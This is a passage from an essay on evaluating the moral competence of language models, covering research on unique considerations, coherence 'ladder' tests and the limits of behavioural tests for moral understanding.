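Zhu and Lazar also report that the models' lists contained 2.26 times as many unique points as the philosophers'. They counted these in 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have the most unique points, which makes the result more impressive. But most of the difference came from points about how to reason or present an answer:

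| Kind of point | Only in philosophers' lists | Only in models' lists |
|---|---|---|
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 | 2,559 |
| Uncertainty and limits of perspective | 285 | 829 |
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 | 878 |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 | 397 |
| Duties and limits of a role | 176 | 173 |

The bottom three rows, which concern what is at stake in the dilemma, total 1,330 for the philosophers and 1,448 for the models, an advantage of only about 9% for the models. Reminders to connect the reasoning to the conclusion are useful, but they apply to an essay on any subject. Zhu and Lazar accept that it is debatable whether such points are moral considerations. They also say their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

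### From single cases to a coherent outlook

Lazar is increasingly confident that current systems can analyse single moral cases well, while May doesn't believe that they have moral competence. They disagree less than they seem to, because Lazar is judging how well models analyse a case and May is asking whether relevant considerations produce the outputs. May's view can't be based on models failing a test, because he argues that adequate tests don't exist yet.

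Both would expect a competent model's judgements to be consistent with one another, and the evidence here is less favourable. In the transitivity test, models' rankings of wrongs often changed with the order of the options. Lazar, Ajayi and Chowdhury also tested coherence, by writing "ladders" of seven statements that differ only in how much of a good or bad thing they describe, then comparing each statement with unrelated ones.

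For example, one ladder might run from curing one patient to curing a million. If a model prefers curing 100 patients to planting a forest in 12 of 20 comparisons, it should prefer curing 1,000 at least as often. The best models followed the expected order in 70% to 80% of cases, while a model that had only been pretrained did so in 10%. When models compared rungs of the same ladder with each other, their answers matched the expected order about 97% of the time. So the models could recognise that curing more patients is better, but they didn't always apply this when comparing cures with something else.

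Some of these failures could be noise, since a win rate from 20 comparisons can shift by a few wins by chance. Many people's choices would also be inconsistent. Lazar argues that people's incoherence does less damage because laws, institutions and other people hold them to account. He worries that if an agent's judgements are incoherent, you can't predict what it will do in a situation unlike those it trained on. A high score for analysing single cases does little to rule this out.

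### Could any behavioural test be enough?

Someone might object that none of these tests can show moral understanding, because no behaviour could. An imitation could write anything that a model writes about the sperm donation. Blockhead, with its stored replies, would pass any test that its authors had anticipated.

The usual reply is that we judge other people by the same kind of evidence. We come to trust a new colleague's moral judgement by listening to her reasons, watching what she does, and seeing whether she changes her mind when the facts change, all without inspecting her brain. If that evidence is enough to trust her, it seems unfair to demand more from a model.

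The reply is right that evidence needn't be conclusive. Suppose researchers write ten new pairs of cases, each with one change that either should or shouldn't alter the verdict. Say that a model that follows the reasons gets each pair right 90% of the time, and one that goes by surface resemblance gets it right 50% of the time. (Both figures are made up.) The chances of getting all ten right are then

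$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$$

A model that follows the reasons would be about 350 times as likely to get a perfect score as one that relies on surface resemblance, so a perfect score would be very strong evidence against surface resemblance. This calculation assumes that the ten pairs are independent. If one shortcut solved them all, such as changing the verdict whenever the text mentions a threat, a perfect score would be much weaker evidence, so the pairs have to differ in many ways.

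The same behaviour can be weaker evidence about a model than about a person. A driving examiner can pass a learner after 40 minutes because people who handle one roundabout well generally handle others. If a car's software had trained on recordings of that exact route, the examiner would need to choose another. Language models, unlike people, have trained on thousands of sample answers to ethics questions and been adjusted to give replies that raters like. Imitation is therefore an unlikely explanation for a person's good reasons but a likely one for a model's until a test rules it out, so it is fair to give models harder and less familiar tests.

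How much a thorough set of tests could prove depends on what understanding is. If it is a set of abilities, as Hills argues, then passing many varied tests is direct evidence of it, just as speaking French in many situations is direct evidence of understanding French. An interpretationist would say much the same. If understanding also requires the right internal process, passing the tests can make it very unlikely that the model is only retrieving memorized answers or matching surface patterns. But researchers would have to alter the model's internal states to confirm that the reasons it gives are the ones that produce its answers.

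A test score can't show whether a model has conscious moral experience. Philosophers have long imagined a "zombie" that behaves exactly as a person does but feels nothing. It would pass every test as often as the person would, so even a perfect score on any number of paired cases wouldn't be evidence either way. We believe that other people feel guilt partly because they are built as we are and came to talk about guilt as we did. Neither is true of a language model, so the comparison with other people gives much less support here than it does for noticing and grasping why.
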